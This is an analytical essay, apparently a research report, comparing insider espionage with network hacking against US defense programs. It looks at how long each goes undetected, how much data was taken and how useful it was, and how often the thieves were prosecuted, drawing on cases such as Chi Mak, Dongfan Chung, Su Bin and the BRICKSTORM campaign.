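Herbig also measured how long people spied, which can be much shorter than the time to detection. Hassan Abujihaad, a Navy signalman, began writing to a jihadist website in 2000 and left the Navy in 2002. By 2004, a raid on the London home of the website's founder had turned up a plan of the route of Abujihaad's battle group. American authorities did not arrest Abujihaad until March 2007, after his former roommate had described how upset Abujihaad was at the founder's arrest. He could not have taken anything from his ship after 2002, but investigators took years to find the plan and then charge him.

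### Why the usual figure for hackers is so low

Mandiant publishes the best-known figures for dwell time, which is how long an intrusion goes undetected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a short news digest, gives the 2015 median as 146 days. From these figures, companies appear to catch hackers about ten times faster than they did a decade ago.

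Much of the improvement probably comes from the ransomware attacks among Mandiant's cases, rather than from faster detection of spies. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to unlock them. They have to reveal themselves to get paid, so the victim often learns about the attack on the day the criminals choose, whereas spies have every reason to stay hidden.

A median that combines ransomware and espionage can fail to show how long spies go undetected. Suppose investigators handle 100 intrusions, 60 by ransomware gangs that go undetected for 5 days each and 40 by spies that go undetected for 300 days each. The median is 5 days, and it would still be 5 days if the spies went undetected for 600. If instead the gangs carried out 40 of the intrusions and the spies 60, the median would rise to 300 days, even though each kind was detected as quickly as before.

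The mix of cases affects the real figures too. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for both categories, almost nine times the overall median.

The 122-day dwell time is unusual in covering insiders as well as hackers, since some of these workers count as insiders. But many of the workers may steal nothing, so their dwell time may only measure how long they kept a job. The figure therefore does not show that companies take equally long to notice insiders and hackers.

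Some hackers go undetected for much longer than 122 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, September 2025) describes a campaign by suspected Chinese hackers against American law firms, software companies and other businesses. The hackers remained undetected for an average of 393 days. Their backdoor, BRICKSTORM, is a program that lets them return to a network. They installed it on network appliances that cannot run the usual monitoring software and that companies often leave off their equipment lists.

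The average of 393 days is not directly comparable with the median of 122 days, because a few very long intrusions can greatly raise an average. Defense contractors were also not the main targets of this campaign. Still, the campaign shows how long skilled spies can stay in the networks of companies that could afford decent security, and small defense suppliers are unlikely to detect them sooner.

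### Tips and technical traces

Insider theft looks like ordinary work, so the leads that expose it often come from other people. A tip led investigators to Mak, and investigating Mak led them to Chung. Larry Wu-tai Chin, a CIA translator, began spying for China during the Second World War, and a defector eventually betrayed him, according to ProPublica. He confessed in 1985, about four decades after he began. Better internal security at the CIA could not have controlled when the defector came forward.

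Hackers leave traces that outsiders can find, such as malicious programs and the internet addresses used to control them. Once one victim identifies such a program, thousands of other companies can search for it. Insiders leave no real equivalent, so learning how Chung used correction fluid on his documents does not help a company catch an engineer with a flash drive.

This helps explain why outsiders discover so many intrusions. In 2025, 52 percent of victims in Mandiant's data first detected the intrusion themselves, up from 43 percent in 2024. Another 34 percent learned of it from an outside party, according to Briefly. The remaining 14 percent presumably learned of it from the attackers' ransom notes.

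Skilled hackers can make the traces they leave much less useful to other victims. Across the BRICKSTORM investigations, Yoder and colleagues never saw the hackers reuse a malware sample or a control address at another victim, so a list of addresses from one company would have been nearly useless to the next. Google instead published rules for recognizing patterns in the malware's code. Several companies found the backdoor by running such rules on their backups.

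The hackers also adapted to investigators. In one case, they installed a new copy of the backdoor after the victim had begun responding, and set it to stay dormant until a date months away. In several other cases, they had removed the program, so investigators could find it only in old backups.

Companies commonly keep logs, the automatic records of activity on their systems, for 90 days, so the logs would cover less than a quarter of a 393-day intrusion. In many of the BRICKSTORM cases, the traces of the original break-in had disappeared by the time anyone looked. If investigators dated an intrusion from the oldest surviving trace, the real average could be longer than 393 days.

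Insiders can leave evidence that lasts much longer than the traces of a network intrusion. Chung still had his correspondence from the 1980s when agents arrived in 2006, and a company hacked in the 1980s would almost certainly have had no logs left by then. Because investigators can still discover an insider theft after twenty years, when an intrusion will usually have left nothing to find, the known cases probably make insiders look slower to catch, relative to hackers, than they are.

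### The thefts nobody has found

Some people have tried to estimate how many insiders have never been caught. Brett Kingstone, a businessman who lectured for the FBI and defense contractors, told the Monitor in 2009 that more than 3,500 Chinese operatives were in the United States on student or work visas to steal secrets. The article gives no basis for the figure. Nobody can count undiscovered thefts directly, but simple arithmetic shows how badly they can distort the picture given by known cases.

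Suppose a theft has a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, independent of other years. The probability that it is still undiscovered after ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, and a table of cases compiled then would omit such thefts. The 65 percent discovered within those ten years would have an average delay of about 4.6 years, counting in whole years. The average for all the thefts, including those discovered later, is ten years.

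Looking only at known cases can also hide a large difference between the two channels. Suppose each insider theft has a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, and each hack has a 5 percent chance. After ten years, about 60 percent of the hacks would still be secret. The known hacks would have taken an average of 5.1 years to discover, compared with 4.6 years for the known insider thefts. The two channels would therefore seem almost equally hard to detect, although the true averages would be 20 years for hacks and 10 years for insider thefts.

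These yearly chances are invented, and real ones change over time. A defector or an arrest can suddenly expose an insider who has gone undetected for decades, and a new detection tool can suddenly expose hackers. When Google released its BRICKSTORM scanner, Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, said he had "no doubt" that companies would use its tools and find evidence of break-ins, according to CyberScoop. He expected some of the intrusions to be over already. The scanner would have found little at any company that had kept neither its logs nor its old backups.

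## How much did each channel take, and how much of it was usable?

Hackers have usually taken more data than insiders, but they probably got less out of each file. Although the amounts are fairly easy to compare, the files' usefulness is much harder to compare because the engineers who received them work for governments that don't discuss it. The best evidence comes from a sentencing dispute, the aircraft that China went on to build, and the records of East Germany's spies.

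### The thefts on one scale

Chung kept paper and the hackers copied files, so comparing how much they took means converting his pages into bytes. His 300,000 pages would come to about 0.9 gigabytes as plain text, at 3 kilobytes per page, or 15 gigabytes as black-and-white scans, at 50 kilobytes per page.

The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which then led American counterintelligence policy, made a similar calculation in a report to Congress. It used the lower count of 250,000 pages, at 2 kilobytes each, for a total of 488 megabytes. The printed pages would have filled nearly four filing cabinets, but the text would fit on a 75-cent CD.

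Both text estimates leave out drawings, and Chung's binders were full of engineering material. A scan of a detailed drawing might take up 1 megabyte. If every page were that large, his library would total 300 gigabytes, more than four times what the hackers claimed to have taken on the C-17. The table uses 15 gigabytes as a reasonable middle value.

| Theft | Channel | Reported amount | Compared with Chung's papers |
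|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 files in the Su Bin case | Network intrusion | 220 megabytes | 0.015 times |
| Dongfan Chung | Insider theft | 300,000 pages | 1 |
| Australian aerospace supplier | Network intrusion | 30 gigabytes | 2 times |
| C-17 files in the Su Bin case | Network intrusion | 65 gigabytes (the hackers' claim) | 4.3 times |
| Navy contractor, 2018 | Network intrusion | 614 gigabytes | 41 times |
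| F-35 contractors | Network intrusion | "Several terabytes" | 200 times, if that means 3 terabytes |
| Harold Martin | Insider theft | 50 terabytes (alleged) | About 3,300 times |

Martin, the government contractor accused of hoarding files at home, is a large exception to the pattern. Some experts put all Chinese thefts of data on American fighters, radars, missiles and engines over 15 years at about 50 terabytes, the same as the figure for Martin, according to The Washington Post's *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019). Both figures are rough, but they show that one insider can take as much digital data as a whole hacking campaign. Chung's library was small largely because he started collecting when engineers worked on paper.

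The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive judged in 2011 that cyber tools were already a larger threat than traditional espionage. It counted an employee who copies files to a thumb drive for a foreign rival as collection in cyberspace, so its judgment does not mean that it considered hackers a larger threat than insiders.

The office also treated Chung's hoard as a sign of how much he could have passed to China. That inference is weak because the agents counted the pages he still had. He may have sent copies of many of them or very few, and he may have sent other papers without keeping a copy.

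### More data, more to read

A thief who copies whole folders also gets duplicates, superseded drafts and files unrelated to the design, so someone has to sort through them all. At 50 kilobytes a page, 65 gigabytes is about 1.3 million pages. An engineer who spent one minute on each page would need almost 11 working years, and 3 terabytes would take about 500. A large institute could divide the work and use keyword searches, but it would still need people who could recognize a useful page in a foreign language.

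Su Bin's choices suggest that an informed thief wants little of a company's data. He marked 146 files and folders on a directory listing of 1,467 pages. If each page had about 40 entries, he picked roughly one entry in 400. The folders may have held many files, so the share of the data he wanted could have been much larger.

An insider can make this selection at work, and has usually read the files already. Chi Mak's disk held three encrypted files. Peter Williams sold eight exploit components and admitted causing a loss of $35 million, an average of about $4.4 million per component. But an expert's collection can also contain plenty of trivia. Chung was less selective, and his hoard included task lists for an antenna that NASA never installed.

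### What seven manuals were worth

Prosecutors in Su's case put a dollar value on a small part of the C-17 material because federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses. Colonel Amanda Myers, who managed the C-17 program for the Air Force, valued seven technical orders, which are official manuals for the aircraft.

Myers estimated the engineering hours that went into an average page and valued them at $200 an hour, a rate based on Boeing's 2010 contract. An illustrated page cost more than a page of text. Using the 2016 manuals, she arrived at $1,875,020. She could not repeat the calculation exactly for 2010, when the thefts began, because nobody knew how many pages had been illustrated then. She therefore assumed that every page was text, which gave a minimum of $1,527,200, only $27,200 above the $1.5 million threshold for a longer recommended sentence.

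The defense's expert, Timothy Sestak, estimated $742,177.50. He argued that manufacturers reuse text from one aircraft's manuals in the next and that each page costs less as a program matures. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that Sestak had not examined the manuals and had never worked on the C-17, and that nobody could check his adjustments. Prosecutors also pointed out that if the early work cost the most, Myers had left that cost out by using a rate from late in the program.

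The prosecutors made the stronger argument, because Myers used contract rates and showed her method. But Sestak's point about reuse is sensible, because an average cost per page is the same for a page that took weeks of analysis and one that an engineer copied from an older manual. The government's figures also varied with the method. Under another of its models, which used a rate of $250 an hour for some of the work, the loss came to more than $3 million.

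Scaling these figures up to the whole theft would give an absurd total. The seven manuals average about $268,000 each on the 2016 figures. At that price, the 85,000 files in the prosecutors' account would be worth nearly $23 billion, even though they included brochures.

A single document can also be worth far more than the average. The F-35 flight test plan took 59,959 hours to write. At Myers's rate of $200 an hour, that is about $12 million, more than six times the value she gave all seven C-17 manuals. Lockheed's actual costs may have differed, and prosecutors did not include the plan in their loss figure.

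Replacement cost measures what the owner spent, but the owner still has the manuals after the theft. It also leaves out any sales the owner loses later, as the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive pointed out. American civil courts try to account for those sales by estimating lost profits or a reasonable royalty. That works for a paint formula, but US law stops Boeing from selling the C-17 to China, so Boeing lost no sales there because of the theft.

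For weapons, the bigger omissions from replacement cost are the time a rival saves and what it learns about fighting the aircraft. Replacement cost can also overstate the data's value to a rival, since instructions for maintaining a C-17 are worth less to someone who doesn't have one. Su complained that a Chinese company paid him only $5,000 for C-17 data, but the price may have been low because he had few other buyers.

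Estimates for the whole American economy are much less reliable. The office found academic estimates of annual losses from economic espionage ranging from $2 billion to $400 billion or more, and called the range meaningless.

### Can engineers build a fighter from stolen files?

The best-known skeptics, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could respond to Britain's battleship Dreadnought with a comparable ship, but a century later, they write, China was struggling to build fighters as good as America's.

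They begin by arguing that to understand stolen test data, engineers need laboratories, test ranges and specialists like those that produced it. The United States has a climatic laboratory in Florida and a vast test range in Nevada, and a country without such facilities would have to build them first.

Tacit knowledge is the know-how that engineers don't write down. In the Washington Post article, the Gillis describe a material called Fogbank, which the United States made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. When the Navy began refurbishing the warheads, the people who had made Fogbank had left. Reproducing it cost $69 million and took more than ten years.

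Fogbank shows how hard it is to rebuild a technology without experts or documents, because the people who had made it were gone and had left no written records. It is a less convincing example for theft, since a thief with stolen files at least has the documents.

Soviet spies obtained designs for Concorde, but an intelligence analyst quoted by the Gillis said that Soviet technology and metallurgy were not good enough to reconstruct it. The Soviet copy, the Tu-144, first flew two months before Concorde did, but it carried passengers for only about seven months. Soviet engineers could therefore build a similar aircraft but could not make it a practical airliner.

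Information about stealth also spread faster than the ability to use it. A Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and Russia and China examined the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft lost over Serbia in the 1990s. Yet the United States was still unrivaled in stealth technology in 2019, according to The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

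The Gillis think stolen files help most when a country is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve. The last stage of a project is often the most expensive, so a stolen answer to a late problem could save a lot of money. Engineers on the F-117 estimated that the final 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost.

Others have found similar limits on China's ability to absorb foreign technology. A 2015 Belfer Center policy brief argues that China struggled to benefit even from foreign data it had obtained legally. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) argues that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them through its economy, and notes that foreign innovations are hard to absorb without the tacit knowledge behind them.

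### Objections to the skeptics

The journal published an exchange on the Gillis' article (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2019). There are several reasons not to find it too reassuring.

A theft can be valuable even if the thief never catches up. If a stolen test report saves Chinese engineers two years on a radar, the radar may still be worse than the American one, but their air force gets it two years earlier. Frank Kendall described the damage to the F-35 program in these terms. Measuring this gain would require comparing China's fighters with the ones it would have built without the stolen files, which nobody can observe. Comparing them with American fighters doesn't measure it.

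The argument about tacit knowledge also applies mainly to building things. A country that wants to shoot down an F-35 does not need to manufacture its engine. The heat maps and radar details on the NSA's slide would help, and the country's engineers could use them with skills they already had. A working exploit needs even less interpretation, since someone with ordinary hacking skills may be able to run it.

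China's ability to use what it steals has also improved. In 2014 James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, told a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, that manufacturing was no longer an obstacle to Chinese weapons production, although research still was in most areas. A factory that could not use stolen files in 2009 may be able to use them ten years later, if they are not out of date by then.

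In their 2019 article, the Gillis' main Chinese example was the country's failure to produce reliable, powerful turbofan engines for its modern fighters. China has since put Chinese-made engines in its J-20 stealth fighters. Those engines may still be inferior to their American equivalents, but the failure was evidently less lasting than the article suggested.

In *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology. It also lists the difficulty of copying advanced technologies as a limit on this strategy. The two claims are compatible because absorption includes legal purchases and joint projects as well as theft.

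Lewis also gives theft a smaller role. He attributed the better quality of Chinese manufacturing to a transfer of skills, and said that foreign investment had been China's largest source of technology. A worker in a joint factory can learn by watching experienced colleagues and asking them questions. If Lewis was right, the most important transfer of tacit knowledge did not require spying or hacking.

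### Chinese aircraft that look familiar

The Chinese aircraft most often cited as supposed copies are the J-20 and J-31 fighters, which people compare with the F-22 and F-35, and the Y-20 transport, which Defense News called a C-17 look-alike. The newspaper also reported that the Y-20's manufacturer, Xian Aircraft Industrial Corporation, was under suspicion in the Su Bin case.

Su emailed the F-35 test plan to his partner in May 2012, too late to shape the J-20 prototype, which had first flown in January 2011. The plan could still have helped with the J-20's later testing. Other hackers were inside F-35 contractors by 2009, so their files could have arrived in time for some of the design work. The J-31 first flew in October 2012, five months after Su's email, which left little time to build anything from the test plan.

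The Y-20 is a better candidate. It first flew in January 2013, three years after the hacker got into Boeing. Its designers had probably settled its basic shape by 2010, and large military transports tend to look alike, with high wings and a ramp at the back. But the designers still had years of detailed design and testing ahead, and the C-17 material included drawings, revisions and flight test documents. Some of the items Su marked were about testing, which would have suited a program at that stage, although he may have marked them only because he thought they would sell.

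Su also reported that nobody in the Chinese industry had seen the C-17 files before he showed them to experts in February 2010. If he was telling the truth and those experts knew the Y-20 project, its designers had worked without the files until then.

Even if the designers used the files, they did not reproduce the whole C-17. The first Y-20s flew with engines of a decades-old Russian design. This fits the Gillis' view that a country can copy an aircraft's layout long before it can make the engine.

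Su's own claims about the material are poor evidence of its usefulness. He wrote that the F-35 data would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders", and that the files on the unnamed Project A were vital to speeding up China's own version. He was trying to sell the files, and he wrote before anyone had built anything with them.

### What East Germany got from its spies

Researchers can rarely measure the benefits of espionage, but they can for some Cold War espionage because records survived from the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses a Stasi database listing 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989.

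Stasi evaluators had tagged each item with keywords such as "microcomputer" or "metallurgy". Glitz and Meyersson used the tags to assign the items to 16 industries. They then asked whether East Germany gained on West Germany in the industries it had received the most information about.

They compared the two countries' total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital. Their main result was roughly:

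change in the productivity gap over three years = −0.049 × (items received per million euros of output) + other factors

The other factors included patents, the size of the gap at the start, and lasting differences between industries. Productivity was measured in logarithms, so the gap is approximately a percentage. Information typically differed between industries and years by 1.4 items per million euros (one standard deviation). Multiplying this by 0.049 gives a reduction in the gap of about 6.9 percentage points. The published version's estimate was 7.3 points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022).

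Something else may have caused both the spying and the growth. A chart from the study, published by the American Economic Association, shows that East German output of computers and polyester silk rose and fell with the flow of stolen reports. A government that decides to build computers will tell its factories to make them and its spies to find out about them, so output and the flow of reports would rise together even if the reports were useless.

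Glitz and Meyersson tried to deal with this in two ways. First, they looked only at changes they could predict from informants already in place in 1970, before later governments set their priorities. Second, they looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate, −0.066 and −0.121.

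As a further check, they tested whether East German spying predicted the productivity of 18 other countries relative to West Germany. The Stasi did not share its reports with those countries, so there should have been no link. They found a statistically significant link only for Luxembourg, at the 10 percent level, and with 18 tests one or two such results would be likely by chance.

The size of the overall benefit is less certain. In 2017 Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the average productivity gap in 1989, which was 189 percent, would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. In the published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), they concluded that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower. On that measure, the 2017 estimate comes to only 2 or 3 percent, depending on how one defines the gap. The two estimates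 differ so much that it would be unwise to treat either as exact.

Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, and it was greatest in industries whose technology was already close to West Germany's. This supports the Gillis' claim that stolen information is most useful to a country that has almost caught up.

Electronics gained a lot even though it was far behind. Its gap in 1989 was 416 percent, and the 2017 version estimated that it would have been 562 percent without espionage. East German companies could ask the Stasi for the technology they needed. In November 1986, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, requested documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. Several informants delivered parts of the technology in 1988, and the Stasi recorded the order as partly fulfilled. The company received documents as well as chips that its engineers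 could take apart.

One drawback of espionage for East Germany was that industries that received more stolen information tended to do less research of their own, as measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis has argued that the Stasi's technical espionage ultimately failed because secrecy is bad for science. Glitz and Meyersson consider the program a success, but they also found that East Germany was still far behind after two decades of it.

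Their study is a limited guide to modern weapons theft. Its 16 industries did not include aerospace or the military. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from a Barcelona economics institute, also warns that East Germany had a planned economy and faced a trade embargo, and that spying has changed since. Embargoed companies may have gained more from stolen information than companies that could buy it.

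The study also includes no hackers, so it can't show which channel is more useful. Not all the informants were insiders. The most productive, code-named Froebel, supplied 5,344 items while working at the East German embassy in Washington. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer. If a few items produced most of the benefit, the number of items an informant delivered would be a poor measure of that informant's value.

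### Know-how per gigabyte

Insiders probably transfer more know-how per gigabyte than hackers because they know which files matter, and some can explain them. When Chung lectured in China, an engineer could ask him why Rockwell had chosen one method of analysis over another, and he could answer with examples from his own work.

The insider's advantage over a hacker is his expertise, which the recipient loses if he hands over a drive and disappears. Chenguang Gong's 3,600 files would contain the same information whether he or a hacker had copied them. An insider's expertise is also narrow. Chung knew about stresses on the shuttle's fuselage, but he may have been little help with the B-1 manuals he sent to China.

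Hackers can also get some of engineers' know-how from documents. John Korstian said that the F-35 test plan reflected the judgment and experience of Lockheed's engineers, including how they generally design such plans. Nicolas DeSimini thought that his presentation on the F-22's missile launcher revealed much of the launcher's engineering. Both men were supporting the prosecution's case that the documents were valuable secrets, so they had reason to stress this. But old revisions and test reports record failures as well as final designs, and a thief who copies a whole server may get years of these records.

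The ratio of useful knowledge to gigabytes can also mislead. A conversation takes up no gigabytes, so any useful conversation scores higher than any stolen server. A hacker who learned a tenth as much per gigabyte as an insider, but took 200 times as many gigabytes, would learn 20 times as much in total. A country building its own fighter might gain more from one engineer who keeps answering questions than from several terabytes of files. A country trying to detect or shoot down the American fighter may need only a few of the right files, and it would matter much less who had copied them.

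## Who is identified and punished for each kind of theft?

American courts have sent many insiders to prison but very few foreign hackers, mainly because of where the thieves live. Mak and Chung lived in Southern California, where FBI agents could search their homes. Su Bin's two partners, who copied Boeing's files, were in China.

### Naming a state, naming a person and making an arrest

To punish someone who stole for a foreign state, investigators have to identify both the state and the thief, and then get the thief into a courtroom. They can stop partway, as when the FBI blamed North Korea in 2014 for hacking Sony Pictures but named no individuals (Hinck and Maurer, *Persistent Enforcement*, 2020).

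Officials can blame a state based on secret intelligence. But to charge a person, prosecutors must show a grand jury or a judge probable cause, and they should be ready to prove the case to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. That is harder when the best evidence comes from spying. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, wrote in 2014 that the government would struggle to prove its first charges against Chinese military hackers without revealing a lot about how it spied on China. The government faces this problem only if the hackers come to court, so indicting people who stay in China is less risky for American intelligence than trying them.

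Insider investigations often start with a suspect. The FBI had identified Chung before it knew what he had taken, and then found a letter linking him to a Chinese official. Chenguang Gong pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets, a charge that does not require prosecutors to name a foreign state.

### Evidence against insiders and hackers

The evidence against an insider is often physical. The FBI recorded Mak with microphones, his relatives had the encrypted disk in their luggage, and Chung's binders were still at his house. Since possession alone can be a crime, the binders were a large part of the case against Chung.

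Prosecutors also have to rule out innocent explanations. Chung said he was collecting documents for a book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese-born engineer gets 15 years in spying for China*. That is hard to reconcile with his use of correction fluid to hide user names and dates. His trips to China were weaker evidence by themselves, since an engineer born there has many ordinary reasons to visit. They mattered because he lectured on the space shuttle and met officials, some affiliated with the Chinese military, as the Justice Department's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2010) describes.

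Hackers leave evidence in the systems they use, including the internet domains they need to control their malware. Someone has to register those domains and maintain the accounts. In May 2014, prosecutors charged five Chinese officers. Two of them had allegedly done this work, and one of the two had also tested the emails that the group sent to victims, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*.

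If the same malware turns up at several companies, one group may have broken into all of them, although groups can also share tools. Hackers who are active on weekdays during Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch, are probably employees in that time zone. But Taiwan, Singapore and Perth keep the same time, and a careful group could change its hours to mislead investigators. Such clues usually point to a country or an organization, and only occasionally to a person.

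Messages can identify people directly. According to Segal's *After a Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next*, emails in Su Bin's case included pictures of military identity cards showing a name, rank, unit and date of birth, so American officials seem to have known who Su's two partners were. Yet when Su pleaded guilty in March 2016, prosecutors had not publicly named or charged either man. Segal thought indicting them would be a relatively easy way to send China a signal.

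### What sentences did they get?

The table covers the main defense cases, along with the 2014 indictment, which concerned other industries.

| Person or group | Part in the theft | Where caught | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi Mak | Insider | United States | Convicted at trial; 293 months |
| Dongfan Chung | Insider | United States | Convicted at trial; 188 months |
| Peter Williams | Insider | United States | Pleaded guilty; 87 months |
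| Chenguang Gong | Insider | United States | Pleaded guilty; the charge carries up to 10 years |
| Xu Yanjun | Officer who recruited insiders | Belgium | Convicted at trial; 240 months, cut to about 80 |
| Su Bin | Chose targets and files for hackers | Canada | Pleaded guilty; 46 months |
| Su's two partners | Hackers | Not caught | Not publicly named or charged when Su pleaded guilty |
| Five officers of Unit 61398 | Hackers and support staff | Not caught | Indicted in 2014 on 31 counts |
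| F-35 intruders reported in 2009 | Hackers | Not caught | No known public charges |

Mak was convicted on five counts at trial, while Su pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy charge with a maximum sentence of five years. Mak's sentence was more than six times as long, but because the convictions differed, the ratio doesn't measure how much more harmful the courts considered his theft. Su's 46 months were about 77 percent of the longest sentence he could have received.

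The secrecy of the material also did not determine the length of the sentence. Prosecutors did not charge Mak with espionage because the information on his disks was unclassified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sentence issued in military data case*, but they still asked for a sentence six years longer than he got. His lawyers asked for 10 years and said afterwards that he had been treated as a "trophy". Chung's convictions for economic espionage did not require classified material either, because the economic espionage law protects trade secrets.

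Mak's relatives also received different punishments. His sister-in-law and nephew received sentences of time served and faced deportation, according to the Department of Justice, although the nephew had encrypted the disk.

### Xu Yanjun's early release

Xu Yanjun, who tried to get GE Aviation's fan design, was the first Chinese government intelligence officer to be extradited to the United States for trial. The Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how the FBI built its case by posing as the GE engineer. In January 2018 the engineer, with GE's cooperation, emailed Xu a two-page company document. Xu later asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's computer and agreed to meet him in Europe. On April 1 Xu arrived in Belgium with cash and photographs of the engineer, and the police arrested him.

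In November 2024 President Biden commuted Xu's sentence on condition that he leave the United States and not return. The Justice Department's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) gives only the national interest as the reason. But the White House acknowledged that the commutation was part of a deal to free three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. Tucker, Madhani and Lee (2024) reported in *China releases 3 Americans imprisoned for years as US returns 4* that the United States returned four people to China.

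Xu had served a little over six and a half years, about a third of his sentence. Biden also granted clemency to Ji Chaoqun, Xu's agent in Chicago, who was serving 96 months. A foreign intelligence officer may therefore serve only part of a long sentence, because his government may have someone to trade for him. Mak and Chung were American citizens, and there is no sign that China tried to bargain for either of them.

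### Was anyone prosecuted for the F-35 intrusions?

Prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone with the F-35 intrusions that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2009. A sealed indictment could exist, since courts can keep charges secret for years. But officials did name a state. In its 2013 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon accused Chinese hackers of compromising weapons systems including the F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Charges Chinese Military with Cyber Espionage*.

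A year later, prosecutors charged the five officers with crimes against companies in nuclear power, metals and solar products, and against a labor union. None of the charges concerned an aircraft program. One likely reason is that the United States was objecting specifically to governments that steal secrets for their companies, which it says it does not do. Evidence about stolen weapons data would also have been more sensitive to present in court.

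Su's conviction comes closest to an exception, because his group had F-35 data. But the court papers do not connect his partners with the earlier intrusions, so his 46-month sentence can't be counted as punishment for those intrusions.

### Why hackers seldom reach an American court

Hinck and Maurer counted 24 cases since 2014 in which American prosecutors charged people over hacking or influence operations that either the prosecutors or the researchers linked to a foreign state. The cases involved 93 foreign nationals, of whom police had arrested only 6 percent, or five or six people. This figure overstates the share of state hackers who are arrested, because it leaves out those whom prosecutors never charged. If prosecutors charge one state hacker in ten, a hypothetical but plausible rate, only about 0.6 percent are arrested.

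There is no comparable arrest rate for insiders. Jaros and colleagues studied only people whom courts had convicted, so the arrest rate in their sample was bound to be close to 100 percent. But once prosecutors have enough evidence to charge an engineer who lives in California, arresting that person is usually easy.

The suspected hackers and foreign officers who reach court have usually traveled abroad. Su was living in Canada, and Xu Yanjun flew to Belgium. In July 2025 Italian police in Milan arrested Xu Zewei, an alleged contract hacker for China's Ministry of State Security, as he got off a plane from China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*. The department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* reports that Italy extradited him in April 2026 and that his co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still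 at large.

In a case that does not involve weapons, Xu Zewei allegedly broke into universities to steal COVID-19 research and took part in a campaign against Microsoft email servers that compromised more than 12,700 American organizations. He has pleaded not guilty and says the police arrested the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*).

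Prosecutors announced the charges against him only in the month of his arrest. If they had announced them earlier, he would probably have stayed in China. In every such case, prosecutors must decide when to announce the charges, because an indictment that publicly blames a hacker also warns him not to travel.

Location partly explains why insiders are punished more often than hackers. Tian Xi and Gu Gen, the alleged insiders at the French engine maker's office in Suzhou, were as safe from American police as hackers in China, and so were the officials who wrote to Chung. Insider prosecutions mostly punish the people who hand over the technology rather than those who ask for it.

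### Did charges and the 2015 agreement reduce hacking?

The United States hoped that naming hackers and threatening sanctions would make China hack less. After the May 2014 indictment, China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). In April 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions on hackers, and by September newspapers were reporting that he was preparing to use them against Chinese companies and individuals.

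On September 25, 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies for trade secrets to gain an economic advantage, or knowingly help others do so. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined what happened next, using the security firm's records on 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state.

The number of networks FireEye found under Chinese attack fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than 5 in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise. But nearly half of the fall came before the agreement, so the agreement cannot explain all of it.

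The 2014 indictment fits the timing better, since FireEye dates the start of the decline to the middle of that year. MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who oversaw the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, also pointed to the indictment. However, Xi Jinping was then bringing military hackers under tighter control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain. Either effort could have reduced hacking without pressure from Washington. FireEye concluded that the decline had several causes, and its timeline can't separate their effects.

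FireEye counted only 262 compromises in almost three and a half years, far too few for 60 or 70 new ones every month, so it must have counted the same intrusion in each month that it remained active. The monthly count could therefore fall when companies removed old intruders, even if hackers were breaking in as often as before.

FireEye's figures are least reliable for the last months before its June 2016 report. Mandiant reported a median of 146 days between intrusion and discovery in 2015, so many victims of a break-in in May 2016 would not have noticed it by the time FireEye published. Some of the final drop probably reflects intrusions that nobody had found yet. The figures also depend on who FireEye's customers were.

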